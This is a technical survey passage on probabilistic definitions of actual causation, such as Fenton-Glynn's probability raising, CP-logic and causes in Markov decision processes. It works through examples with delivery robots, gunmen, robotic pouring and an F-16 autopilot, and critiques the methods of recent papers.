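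Sampling estimates an average well however many variables there are. With 10,000 independent draws, each scored 0 or 1, the standard error is at most 0.005. Sampling is much worse at distinguishing a small score from zero. Suppose there are 20 variables to freeze, weighted as in the traveller's case, and only one contingency reveals the dependence. If that contingency contains one variable, its weight is 1/420, and 10,000 draws will find it about 24 times. If it contains ten variables, its weight is about one in 3.9 million, so the sampler will almost certainly miss it and give an actual cause a score of zero. The rock-throwing benchmark avoids this problem because adding variables to a successful contingency never makes it fail, so small contingencies are enough. According to the paper, finding a rare dependence by sampling can take as much computation as enumeration in the worst case.

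PCI also needs a full causal model, with an equation for every variable and a distribution for the noise. For the robot that failed on the bridge, the score for the choice of route is 0.10, 0.28 or 0.40, depending on whether the two routes have shared, independent or opposed draws. The paper proposes either averaging over all plausible models, weighted by how well they fit the data, or reporting the spread of scores. The spread would be informative here, but the average wouldn't be, because it depends on the relative weights the analyst gave these models at the start. The data can't change those weights, since no record of runs can distinguish the models.

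## Causes that raise the probability of the outcome

Pearl's probability of actual causation and PCI both need an equation for every variable, and no number of runs can show which equations are right. An older approach leaves chance in the equations, and engineers can use repeated trials to test whether an event made the outcome more likely.

### Plain probability raising

Glynn, who later published as Fenton-Glynn, counts Hans Reichenbach, Patrick Suppes and David Lewis among the philosophers who have analysed causation this way. The usual starting point compares conditional probabilities, so that a cause is an event given which the outcome is more likely. But storms are also more likely when a barometer points to "storm", and the barometer doesn't cause them. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, therefore compares interventional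 probabilities:

P(φ | do(X = x)) > P(φ | do(X = x′)).

Here do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x, and x′ is the alternative value. Pushing the barometer's needle to "storm" does not affect the weather, so the barometer fails this test.

The approach suits outcomes that might have happened anyway. Bombarding an unstable atom with neutrons can make it more likely to decay within the next hour. If it does decay, the bombardment seems to be a cause, even though the atom might have decayed without it. The but-for test in a deterministic model is a special case, in which the outcome has probability 1 with the cause and 0 without it.

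Fenton-Glynn uses one story to show two classic problems with probability raising. Two mafia bosses, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's gunman, Sonny, arrives first and shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.5. Barzini's gunman, Turk, gets an opportunity only if Sonny doesn't shoot. Turk then shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.9. The chance that the chief dies in any other way is negligible. Both bosses give their orders, and Sonny kills the chief.

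With both orders, the probability of death is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531. It would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without Corleone's order and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 without Barzini's. Corleone's order therefore lowered the probability of the death it caused, because it usually replaces a good marksman with a poor one. Barzini's order raised the probability but was not a cause, since Turk never fired.

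### Fenton-Glynn's definition

The Halpern-Pearl definitions handle preemption, but they don't apply here because no order guarantees that the chief dies. Fenton-Glynn adapts the original 2001 definition by requiring the cause to raise the probability of the outcome, instead of requiring the outcome to depend on the cause. The definition splits the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate cause X, the outcome and the steps between them, and W contains everything else. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three clauses hold.

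- **PC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **PC2.** For some such split, some alternative x′ and some setting w′ of W, two inequalities hold:
  - (a) P(φ | do(X = x, W = w′)) > P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w′));
  - (b) the same inequality, with any subset of Z also fixed at its actual values on the left-hand side only. It must hold for every such subset.
- **PC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. No smaller set gives the same probabilities in PC2.

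Fixing W removes the influence of other processes that might hide the effect of the cause. As in the 2001 definition, w′ may include values the variables did not actually have.

Inequality (b) checks that the process from the cause to the outcome ran to completion. An event can make an outcome more likely by starting a process that then stops halfway. If we fix the step at which the process stopped, the event no longer makes the outcome more likely. The process could have stopped at any step, so the inequality must hold whichever steps we fix.

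| Candidate | Setting of W | Probability of death with the order | Without it | With the order and the gunman's actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corleone's order | Barzini gives his order, Turk does not shoot | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Barzini's order | Corleone gives his order, Sonny does not shoot | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Corleone's order satisfies both inequalities. Barzini's order satisfies (a) but not (b), because it can lead to the death only through Turk, who did not shoot. No other setting of W makes Barzini's order satisfy both.

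The last column also lets the definition distinguish between runs with the same probabilities. If neither gunman shoots and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack, neither process was completed, so neither order is a cause. If only Turk shoots, and he kills the chief, Barzini's order is a cause and Corleone's is not. Plain probability raising gives each order the same verdict in all these runs.

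Twardy and Korb (2011), in *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths*, proposed a similar extension that resets the intermediate steps to their usual probabilities instead of their actual values. Fenton-Glynn objects that their test therefore counts Corleone's order as relevant to the death by heart attack, and Barzini's as irrelevant when Turk does the killing. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) weigh all the alternative states of a system at once, and their account also covers chance processes. They acknowledge that it ignores intermediate steps when applied over longer periods, so it can't yet deal with processes that fizzle out.

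When an agent has more than two actions, whether an action counts as a cause depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.1 after no dose of a medicine, 0.9 after one dose and 0.5 after two. A doctor gives two doses, and the patient recovers. PC2 requires only that some alternative would have made recovery less likely, so giving two doses counts as a cause. Fenton-Glynn prefers to name the alternative. On this view, giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not, and the patient recovered despite the second dose.

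The definition shares a weakness with the 2001 definition it is based on. It still counts A's loading of B's gun as a cause when C shot the prisoner, because W may include an imagined shot by B. It also sets no minimum rise in probability, so an event that raises the chance of an outcome from 0.500 to 0.501 can be a full cause.

### Conditioning on what happened

Fang (2022), in *On probabilistic reasoning of actual causation*, argues that interventional probabilities suit general causal claims, and that claims about a particular event need counterfactual probabilities. Conditioning on more facts brings one closer to actual causation. Fang's revised definition keeps the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect, but compares counterfactual probabilities. Fang reports that it handles voting, trumping and overlapping cases on which Fenton-Glynn's definition fails.

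In an *overlapping* case, two processes could each have produced the outcome, and other evidence shows that only one of them did. Suppose a tablet has a 0.5 chance of curing a patient's fever and rash together, and a syrup has an independent 0.5 chance of curing the fever and cough together. The patient takes both. The fever and rash disappear but the cough remains, so the tablet worked and the syrup did not. Yet taking the syrup raised the probability of curing the fever from 0.5 to 0.75. Fixing the cough at its actual value does not change this increase, because the cough is not a step between the syrup and the fever. Fenton-Glynn's definition therefore counts the syrup as a cause, unless the model has a separate variable for whether the syrup worked. Conditioning on the cough gives the right answer without that variable, because the cough shows that the syrup failed, so the fever would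 certainly have gone without the syrup.

*Trumping* cases involve a rule of priority. A major and a sergeant both order soldiers to advance, and the soldiers follow the more senior officer with probability 0.9. Only the major's order seems to have caused the advance. But if W includes the major hypothetically staying silent, the sergeant's order raises the probability of an advance from 0 to 0.9, so it counts as a cause too.

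*Voting* produces stranger results. Five people vote for candidate A, one votes for B and nobody votes for C, and the counting machine occasionally loses a vote. If two of A's supporters had voted for C instead, A would have led C by three votes to two, and B's only supporter could have produced a tie by voting for C. The vote for B makes A's victory more likely in that hypothetical election, so it counts as a cause of A's actual victory.

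In a model with only a candidate cause and an outcome, the probability of the outcome with the cause is 1, given that both occurred. The cause therefore raises the counterfactual probability of the outcome whenever there is any chance that the outcome would not have happened without it, that is, whenever the probability of necessity is above 0.

Fang also proposes a stricter option, which keeps Halpern's modified definition but interprets its counterfactuals probabilistically. "Changing X would have removed the outcome" then means that the counterfactual probability of the outcome being absent, had X been changed, is very high, for instance 1. This option requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect significantly, whereas the other requires only a slight increase. Under both options the investigator again needs a causal mechanism, so Fang's revision loses the main practical advantage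 of probability raising.

### Reading causes from a probability tree

Beckers and Vennekens (2014), in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, use a language in which each causal law lists its possible effects and their probabilities. A probability tree branches whenever a law with several possible effects applies, so each path through it is one complete story. In their version of the rock-throwing story, Suzy's throw breaks the bottle with probability 0.9 and Billy's with probability 0.8. If both throw, the bottle breaks with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

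To test whether C caused E in a particular story, one changes the laws and recalculates:

1. Give each law that applied in the story the effect it actually had.
2. Delete the laws that were irrelevant to E.
3. Prevent C, and calculate the probability that E does not happen. If it is above 0, C is a cause.

This probability can be used to rank the causes. Beckers and Vennekens show that several definitions from the literature differ only in which laws they fix in step 1 and delete in step 2. In their own definition, a law is irrelevant if it applied only after E, or if it had not yet applied when E occurred but still could have.

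Suppose that Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's accurate rock arrives a moment later. Billy's law applied after the bottle broke, so step 2 deletes it. With that law deleted, the bottle would certainly survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock would still break the bottle without it. The order of events distinguishes the two throws here, as the variable for Billy's hit did in Halpern's definition.

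Laws that did not apply in the story keep their probabilities. Beckers and Vennekens argue that if Suzy had not thrown, there would be no fact about how accurate her throw would have been. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2015) also lets a law have a second probability for how often an agent *ought* to act in a certain way. This separates what is rare from what is forbidden, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking combines the two.

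### The robot that took the safer road

In the earlier example, a delivery robot took a bridge, where its probability of failure was 0.4, and failed. Suppose it instead takes the road, where the probability is 0.3, and still fails. Was choosing the road a cause of the failure?

The robot failed despite taking the road, which lowered its probability of failure from 0.4 to 0.3. Taking the road is therefore not a cause of the failure under plain probability raising. Fenton-Glynn's definition gives the same result if the model contains only the route and the outcome.

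The counterfactual question is whether the robot, after failing on the road, would have arrived had it taken the bridge. The limits derived earlier for this probability are now max(0, 1 − 0.4/0.3) = 0 and min(1, 0.6/0.3) = 1, so the transition probabilities do not narrow it at all. Counterfactual stability makes it exactly 0. Switching to the bridge makes failure more likely relative to arrival, so under stability a failure on the road could not have become an arrival by the bridge.

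| Model | Would have arrived by the bridge, given the failure | Cause if any chance of arriving is enough | Cause if arriving must be near certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 0 | no | no |
| Independent draws | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Opposed draws | 1 | yes | yes |

The last two columns apply Fang's two options. Under the CP-logic account, the road is a cause with strength 0.6. The law for the bridge never applied in this run, so it keeps its ordinary 0.6 chance of success, as if the draws were independent.

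More detail in the model can reverse Fenton-Glynn's verdict. Suppose only traffic jams stop robots on the road, only gusts stop them on the bridge, and the model has the variables "stuck in a jam" and "stopped by a gust". The robot got stuck in a jam. If we hold "stopped by a gust" at its actual value of "no", the probability of failure is 0.3 by road and 0 by bridge. If we also hold "stuck in a jam" at "yes", the probability by road rises to 1. Choosing the road is now a cause, for the same reason as Corleone's order. It is also a cause under Halpern's modified definition in all three models, because the robot would always have arrived by the bridge with "stopped by a gust" held at "no".

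These verdicts have different uses. Comparing 0.3 with 0.4 is enough to plan tomorrow's deliveries and to show that the robot made a reasonable choice, since it could not have known about the jam. A customer who claims that the bridge would have saved the parcel needs the counterfactual probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1 without evidence about the mechanism. The verdict from the more detailed model identifies the hazard that stopped the robot, which helps in deciding what to fix. But it doesn't account for the gusts the robot might have met on the bridge, so it can't support the customer's claim.

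Plain probability raising is weakest as an account of single runs, because it applies a general claim about bridges to each run. By this standard, the bridge counts as a cause of every failure on the bridge, although under the shared draw three-quarters of those robots would also have failed on the road.

### Correcting a robot that spills

In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) tested whether probability raising can help a robot correct its mistakes. They ran 6,000 simulations of a robot arm pouring marbles from one container into another. They varied how full the source container was, and the target container's capacity and rim diameter relative to the source. The pouring movement was always the same, and a single marble outside the target counted as a spill.

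A causal discovery algorithm, which infers a causal graph from patterns of statistical dependence, analysed 1,000 resampled versions of the data. Each link in the final graph appeared in more than three-quarters of the results. Spills depended directly on fullness, relative diameter and the ratio of the poured volume to the target's capacity. The target's relative capacity affected spills only through that ratio. Neural networks then estimated the probabilities.

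Maldonado and colleagues used a later version of the definition, from Fenton-Glynn's 2021 book *Causation*. As they state it, the test follows one path from cause to outcome and holds all variables off the path at their actual values. With imagined values gone, the sergeant's order and the vote for B no longer count as causes. To choose a correction after a spill, their program takes one variable at a time and follows three steps:

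1. Find the alternative values that would have made a spill less likely, according to the definition.
2. Keep those with a predicted spill probability below a chosen threshold.
3. Pick the value closest to the actual one.

Four spills illustrate the results. Diameter and capacity are relative to the source container.

| Spill | Fullness | Capacity | Diameter | Change that reduces the predicted probability to about 0.2 |
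|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.70 | diameter to 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.10 | none needed, since spills were already rare |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.98 | diameter to 1.02, or fullness to 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.08 | fullness to 0.53 |

For the third spill, a slightly wider rim was enough to reduce the probability of a spill from about 0.6 to 0.2. Maldonado and colleagues expect that a human observer would have chosen a much larger change.

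They then simulated 3,000 new trials, of which 1,216 ended in a spill, and looked for corrections with a predicted spill probability below 0.1.

| Variable changed | Spills with a suitable correction | Success rate with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 97.9% | 88.7% |
| Fullness | 59% | 86.9% |
| Capacity | 2.7% | not tested |

Changing the diameter led to a clean pour for about 87% of spills, and changing the fullness did so for about 51%. Both success rates are below the 90% threshold. Choosing the closest acceptable value puts each correction near the edge of the safe range, where small errors in the estimates matter most. When the researchers repeated the corrected pour ten times for each of 100 spills, some corrections worked only six or seven times.

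This is good evidence that the program finds useful corrections, but not that it identifies causes. The causal test in step 1 rarely affects which correction the program chooses. If the actual setting had a spill probability above 0.1, any alternative below 0.1 made a spill less likely, so a program that only searched for the nearest setting with a predicted probability below 0.1 would almost always choose the same correction. Maldonado and colleagues describe an earlier method by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro that searches in a similar way and can change several variables at once, but they did not compare its success rate with their own. They also give no success rate for repeating all 1,216 trials unchanged. The second spill in the table suggests that some would have succeeded.

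The first spill shows why the threshold was necessary. For some alternative values, fullness met the definition of a cause by a very small margin, but changing it to those values would have been useless as a correction because a spill would still have been very likely.

Pouring more than the target can hold should almost always cause a spill, but the predicted probability never exceeded 0.88 when averaged over the other variables, apparently because the networks smoothed out a sharp change. The method also assumes that no unobserved variable affects the outcome. This assumption is reasonable in a simulation whose inputs the researchers chose, but harder to defend in a kitchen. A real robot may also have only two containers to choose from, and reducing the fullness means pouring fewer marbles.

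The success rates are interventional because they come from new pours. They measure how often a wider rim prevents a spill, not whether the narrow rim caused the original spill. The simulator could help test that directly by restoring the exact arrangement of marbles from the spilled trial and changing only the diameter.

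## Causes as sets of states in Markov models

Engineers often have a model of a system before anything goes wrong. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, uses such models to prove whether a system meets its specification. For a Markov decision process, a program called a model checker can compute the highest probability, over all policies, that a run ends in failure. If this probability is 0.41 for a delivery robot, engineers know whether the robot meets a safety requirement, but not which situations account for the risk.

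*On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) applies probability raising to sets of states. *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) is a longer treatment with full proofs and some stronger results.

### Strict and global causes

Let the effect E be a set of states in which runs end, such as failed deliveries, and let the candidate cause C be a set of other states. Baier and colleagues define two kinds of cause.

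- C is a **global cause** if, for every policy under which a run can reach C, P(reach E | reach C) > P(reach E).
- C is a **strict cause** if, for every state c in C and every policy under which a run can reach c before the rest of C, P(reach E | c is the first state of C reached) > P(reach E).

In both cases, for each state of C, some run must be able to reach it without first passing through another state of C, which excludes redundant states. A policy's choices may depend on everything that has happened so far in the run.

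To see how the definitions differ, suppose a robot leaves its depot and finds ice with probability 0.3, gravel with probability 0.3 and clear ground with probability 0.4. It fails with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.3 on gravel. On clear ground it can choose the main road, where it fails with probability 0.1, or a shortcut, where it fails with probability 0.2. Its overall probability of failure is 0.24 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.37 if it always takes the main road and 0.41 if it always takes the shortcut.

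| Candidate | Probability of failure after reaching it | Strict cause | Global cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Gravel | 0.3 | no | no |
| Ice and gravel | 0.55 | no | yes |

Gravel fails both tests because a robot on gravel is safer than the average robot. Ice and gravel together form a global cause because the danger of ice outweighs the relative safety of gravel. The probability for a set is a weighted average of the probabilities for its states, so every strict cause is also a global cause. For a single state, the two definitions are equivalent.

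Baier and colleagues recommend strict causes for finding states that a system should avoid. Global causes suit cases where something else determines the candidate causes. For example, a sensor may report only "rough ground", so a monitor can't distinguish ice from gravel. Or each agent may control certain states, and the question is whose states account for the failures.

Neither definition uses interventions, so a symptom can count as a cause. If each state includes a barometer reading, the states in which the barometer points to "storm" can form a strict cause of the storm. Fenton-Glynn's definition rules this out.

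### The requirement over every policy

The inequalities must hold for every policy, so one dangerous option elsewhere can disqualify a cause. If the shortcut fails with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, a robot that always takes it has an overall failure probability of 0.57. This exceeds 0.55, so ice and gravel no longer form a global cause. Ice alone is still a strict cause, but clear ground isn't, because the robot can take the main road from there. If the model has a separate state for being on the shortcut, that state is also a strict cause, since 0.6 exceeds 0.57.

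Whether a state counts as a cause can also depend on policies that choose actions at random. In an example by Baier and colleagues, one action always leads to failure. Another leads with probability 1/2 to a state c, from which half of all runs fail, and otherwise to safety. A policy that always picks the second action satisfies the condition for c, because the probability of failure is 1/2 after reaching c and only 1/4 overall. A policy that always picks the first action never reaches c, so the condition doesn't apply to it. But a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the actions can reach c, and its overall failure probability is 5/8, which exceeds 1/2, so c is not a cause.

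The requirement makes sense for a designer who doesn't yet know how the agent will act. It is too strict for explaining the behaviour of an agent whose policy is known. In that case, one can apply the definitions to the Markov chain that the policy produces. Baier and colleagues also suggest considering only policies that obey a given rule or match the actions in a log file.

The definitions apply to states, but an investigator may want to know whether an action was a cause. To test an action in state s, Baier and colleagues make two copies of the model. In the first copy the agent must take the action in s, and in the second it must not. A new initial state leads to each copy of s with probability 1/2. The action raises the probability of failure if s in the first copy is a strict cause in the combined model. A policy may behave differently in the two copies, so the action passes the test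 only if the lowest probability of failure after it is greater than the highest probability of failure without it. The original shortcut passes, because 0.2 > 0.1. The method requires that a run can't return to s.

### The cost of checking

To refute a single state c, a policy should be as safe as possible after c and as dangerous as possible elsewhere. This gives a fast test:

1. Compute w, the lowest probability of failure from c under any policy.
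2. Replace the actions in c with a single action that leads to failure with probability w. Compute q, the highest probability of failure from the start.
3. If q < w, c is a cause. If q > w, it is not. If they are equal, c is a cause unless a policy that attains q can reach c.

The most dangerous policy may avoid c altogether, but it still matters when q > w. A policy that usually follows it but occasionally heads for c then has an overall failure probability above w, as in the coin-toss example. *Probabilistic Causality in Markovian Models* (Ziemek, 2024) makes the same comparison in a small decision process. The effect follows one state with probability at least 3/4, while its overall probability is at most 13/24, so the state is a cause.

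A global cause is harder to check because the policy affects how often runs reach each state in the set. Baier and colleagues describe a refuting policy by the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, and show that these numbers must satisfy linear constraints and one quadratic inequality.

| Task | Strict cause | Global cause |
|---|---|---|
| Check a set in a Markov chain | polynomial time | polynomial time |
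| Check a set in a decision process | polynomial time | in co-NP |
| Decide whether any cause exists | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The conference paper had shown only that a computer could check a global cause using polynomial memory. No one has proved that the problem is hard, so a fast method may still exist.

Deciding whether any cause exists is easy. It is enough to test the states one at a time, because the most dangerous state of a global cause is always a strict cause by itself. There may be no cause. For example, if a robot is certain to fail whatever happens, no state can raise the probability of failure.

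These results measure running time against the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so they may be less of an improvement over the results for Halpern's definition than they appear.

### Ranking causes

A state can be a cause and still account for few failures. Baier and colleagues therefore treat a cause as an alarm that goes off when a run enters C, and borrow four measures from statistics:

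- **Precision** is P(reach E | reach C), the share of alarms that a failure follows.
- **Recall** is P(reach C | reach E), the share of failures that follow an alarm.
- The **coverage ratio** is the probability of a failure after an alarm divided by the probability of a failure without one.
- The **f-score** combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

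Recall, coverage ratio and f-score depend on the policy, so a cause's value for each measure is the lowest it has under any policy. For the robot with the original shortcut, all three are lowest under the policy that always takes the shortcut, because that policy adds failures that the alarm misses.

| Cause | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 0.68 |
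| Ice and gravel | 0.55 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.65 |

Computing all of these values takes polynomial time, as does finding the strict cause with the best recall. This cause consists of the states that are strict causes by themselves and that a run can reach before any other such state. It also has the best coverage ratio. For global causes, even deciding whether one exists with a given recall or f-score is NP-hard. Adding a low-risk state such as gravel covers more failures, but it reduces the margin by which the set exceeds the average risk. Choosing the best states to add resembles the knapsack problem, and Baier and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reduction from that problem.

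The f-score can favour a state closer to the failure. In one of their examples, an early state has precision 3/4 and recall 3/5, giving an f-score of 0.67. A later state on the same path has the same recall but precision 1, which raises the f-score to 0.75. The f-score is therefore a better measure of prediction than of explanation. An alarm that goes off when the robot is already toppling would score very well but reveal little about why robots fall.

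### A formula for actual causes in Markov chains

Baier and colleagues' definitions hold nothing fixed, so they have no counterpart to Halpern's contingency. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, try to restore the contingency by carrying Fenton-Glynn's definition over to Markov chains. They consider acyclic chains, in which a run can't return to a state it has left, and assume that the agent's policy is already part of the chain.

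Let e stand for the effect and c for the candidate cause, each a statement that is true in some states and false in others. Let W be the set of propositions to hold fixed. The formula, written in a temporal logic called HyperPCTL, is in essence

∃σ ∀σ′: P_σ(¬e U (c ∧ P(◇e) > 0)) > P_σ′(¬c U e), and runs from σ and σ′ agree on W.

Here σ and σ′ are starting states, "A U B" means that A holds until B does, and ◇e means that e eventually holds. Rafieioskouei and colleagues call the runs from σ the actual world and the runs from σ′ the counterfactual world. They describe the left side as the probability of reaching the effect after the cause in the actual world. The right side is the probability of reaching the effect without the cause in the counterfactual world. Two runs agree on W if the propositions in W go through the same sequence of values in both, even if a value lasts longer in one run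 than in the other.

Their example is a car that must climb out of a valley to a flag at position 0.6. The car fails if it stops short of the flag. From the start, noise takes it to one of two states, each with probability 0.5. In state A, it is at position 0.3 with velocity 0.01 and is still accelerating. In state B, it is at position 0.4 with velocity 0.03 and has stopped accelerating. From A, the car moves with probability 0.7 to a state where it fails 90% of the time, and otherwise to one where it fails 20% of the time. From B, it fails with probability 0.3. W is empty, and both worlds begin at the same starting state. Rafieioskouei and colleagues conclude that A is the cause because

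0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345 > 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

### Problems with the formula

These are joint probabilities. The first is the chance that the car passes through A *and* then fails, so it depends on both how often the car reaches A and how likely it is to fail from there. The conditional probabilities of failure are 0.69 from A and 0.3 from B. A has the higher probability on both measures here, but the measures can rank states differently, as two invented cases show.

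| Probability of reaching the candidate | Failure from there | Failure otherwise | Joint comparison | Cause by the joint comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 < 0.099 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 > 0.09 | yes |

The first candidate always leads to failure but is too rare to count as a cause. The second counts as one even though reaching it makes failure much less likely. Neither result fits the idea that a cause raises the probability of its effect.

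When both worlds begin at the same state and W is empty, the two sides of the comparison add up to the total probability of failure, which is 0.495 for the car. The comparison then only tests whether more than half of all failures pass through the candidate, or in Baier and colleagues' terms, whether its recall is above 1/2.

The formula is weaker than the calculation in the example. Its left side requires only that the run reaches the candidate while failure is still possible, not that it then fails. For A, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.345. B then also counts as a cause, even though it is the safer state, because the car reaches B with probability 0.5 and fails without passing through B with probability 0.345. The formula also needs a limit on where the counterfactual world may begin. If σ′ can be any state, it can be one in which the car has already failed, and the right side is then 1,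 which the left side cannot exceed.

An empty W also removes what was meant to distinguish this approach from plain probability raising. Fenton-Glynn holds variables fixed so that a backup process can't hide the effect of a cause, as Barzini's gunman would hide the effect of Corleone's order. With nothing fixed, the backup can still hide that effect. The formula also has no counterpart to Fenton-Glynn's second inequality, which requires that the process from the cause to the outcome ran to completion.

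The most important change is in the meaning of "actual". Fenton-Glynn requires both the cause and the outcome to have happened. In the formula, the actual world is a starting state together with every run that might follow, and the cause and outcome need only be able to happen together. The car never visits A in about 30% of its failures (0.15/0.495). The formula still gives A as the cause, because it does not refer to the run that took place.

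### Searching with a constraint solver

Rafieioskouei and colleagues find causes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetical constraints. The unknowns are which states make up the cause and, for each state, the probabilities on the two sides of the inequality. Each probability is a weighted sum of the probabilities at the next states, and this calculation always ends because the chain is acyclic. The published constraints follow the weaker formula, since they set the left-hand probability to 1 as soon as a run reaches a cause state from which failure is possible.

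Large models overwhelm the solver, so a second method, called abstraction-refinement, begins with a coarser model:

1. Group the states by a few chosen properties, such as whether the position is at least 0.4.
2. Treat each group as one state. Its members may have different transition probabilities, so treat each member's transitions as an available action. The result is a Markov decision process.
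3. Look for a cause whose *lowest* left-hand probability over all policies is above the *highest* right-hand probability. Such a cause also holds in the full model.
4. If there is none, split a group and try again.

For the car, the first grouping has six groups and yields no cause. For the group that contains A, the left side of the comparison is at least 0.1 and the right side is at most 0.15. This group also contains states with failure probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9. Splitting it into three parts isolates A, and the comparison becomes 0.345 against 0.15 again. The researchers tried two rules for choosing which group to split, picking either the one with the most actions or the one with the widest range of failure probabilities.

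### Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and an F-16 autopilot

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested both methods on larger versions of the car problem, a spacecraft that must land on a pad, and an autopilot for a simulated F-16 fighter jet. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning controlled the car and the spacecraft. The autopilot's two tasks were to reach a target speed and to reach a target altitude. The times below are for the largest model in each case, with the faster splitting rule.

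| Task | Number of states in the models | Solving the full model | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 203 to 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar Lander | 115 to 47,915 | 39 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16, speed | 84 to 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, altitude | 101 to 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

The paper's headline efficiency improvement of "up to 95%" refers to running time and doesn't measure how many causes the method finds or whether they are correct. Abstraction cut the time for the largest F-16 models by about 96%, from over two hours to between five and seven minutes. But for a Lunar Lander model with 5,670 states, abstraction with one splitting rule took 18.6 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for the full model. Running time also depended on the model's structure. The full F-16 model with 13,842 states took about 250 times as long as a Lunar Lander model of similar size, because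 its runs were longer and branched less.

In one altitude run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet. The solver identified a state at 1,293 feet with an airspeed of 610, from which the aircraft was certain to violate its G-force limit. From three alternative states, the probability of failure was 0, 0 and 0.19. Rafieioskouei and colleagues explain that the aircraft had gained altitude quickly, so the autopilot corrected abruptly with the elevator, which pushed the G-force too far below zero.

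This compares the risks from different states directly, which fits the idea of probability raising better than the joint probabilities in the car example do. But the cause is a complete state, with values for altitude, speed, pitch and other variables, and the method doesn't identify which of them mattered. Altitude alone can't explain the risk, since one of the safe alternatives was higher, at 1,349 feet. The identified state was also faster than all three alternatives, whose airspeeds were between 552 and 568. An engineer would have to vary speed and altitude separately to find out which needs fixing.

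The Lunar Lander result has the same limitation. The solver identified a state in which the craft was too far to the right of the pad, but a similar state, with the craft slightly higher and closer to the pad, still led to failure with probability 0.76.

The original simulators were deterministic, so the researchers made them probabilistic by adding noise to the next states and drawing the transition probabilities at random. The causes found in these artificial models may therefore differ from the causes under real turbulence. The experiments also didn't include cases with known causes, so they provide evidence of speed but not of accuracy.

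### From a tendency to a particular failure

All of these methods explain why a system tends to fail. A log can link such an explanation to a particular failure by showing whether the run passed through a cause state, but this doesn't establish what would have happened if the run had avoided that state.

Suppose the delivery robot failed on ice. The limits derived earlier for the bridge and the road also apply here, with failure probabilities of 0.8 on ice and 0.1 on the main road. The robot would have arrived by the main road, on clear ground, with probability at least 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. The general explanation is a good guide to this particular failure because ice raises the risk so much that the probability of arrival is similar under every causal mechanism consistent with these failure rates.

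Suppose the robot failed on gravel, which is not a cause under either of Baier and colleagues' definitions. Had the ground been clear, it would have arrived by the main road with probability at least 1 − 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.67. So gravel probably made the difference in this run, even though robots on gravel fail less often than average.

The average probability of failure depends on how likely the robot is to find ice. If the city salts its streets, so that the probability of ice is 0.1 and that of clear ground is 0.6, the overall probability of failure falls to 0.23 by the main road and 0.29 by the shortcut. Both are below 0.3, so gravel becomes a strict cause. The salt does not change what would have happened to the robot that failed on gravel, and the limit for that robot is still 0.67.

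## Causes and responsibility when agents react to one another

In the examples so far, ice, gusts and traffic stopped robots without responding to anything the robots did. Often, though, an outcome depends on several agents who watch one another, such as a doctor and a program that recommends treatments. This is a problem for Halpern's modified definition, which lets an investigator hold any variable at its actual value while changing the candidate cause. Holding a physical fact fixed, such as the fact that Billy's rock missed, at worst describes an odd coincidence. But an agent chooses its action based on what it has seen, so if the candidate cause changes what the agent sees, holding its later action fixed describes an agent that ignores its own policy.

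Triantafyllou and colleagues studied this problem in the 2022 paper that extended the causal translation of decision processes to several agents. In their model, each agent sees only part of the state and summarises what it has seen and done so far in an *information state*. The information state has its own equation, and the agent's action depends only on the information state and noise. Only actions can be causes or contingencies, and the investigator knows the equations and the context.

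### Two poisonings

In the first case, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned.

| Situation | First chance | Second chance | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | poisons | does nothing | dies |
| No poison at the first chance | does nothing | poisons | dies |
| No poison at the first chance, second action held fixed | does nothing | does nothing | lives |

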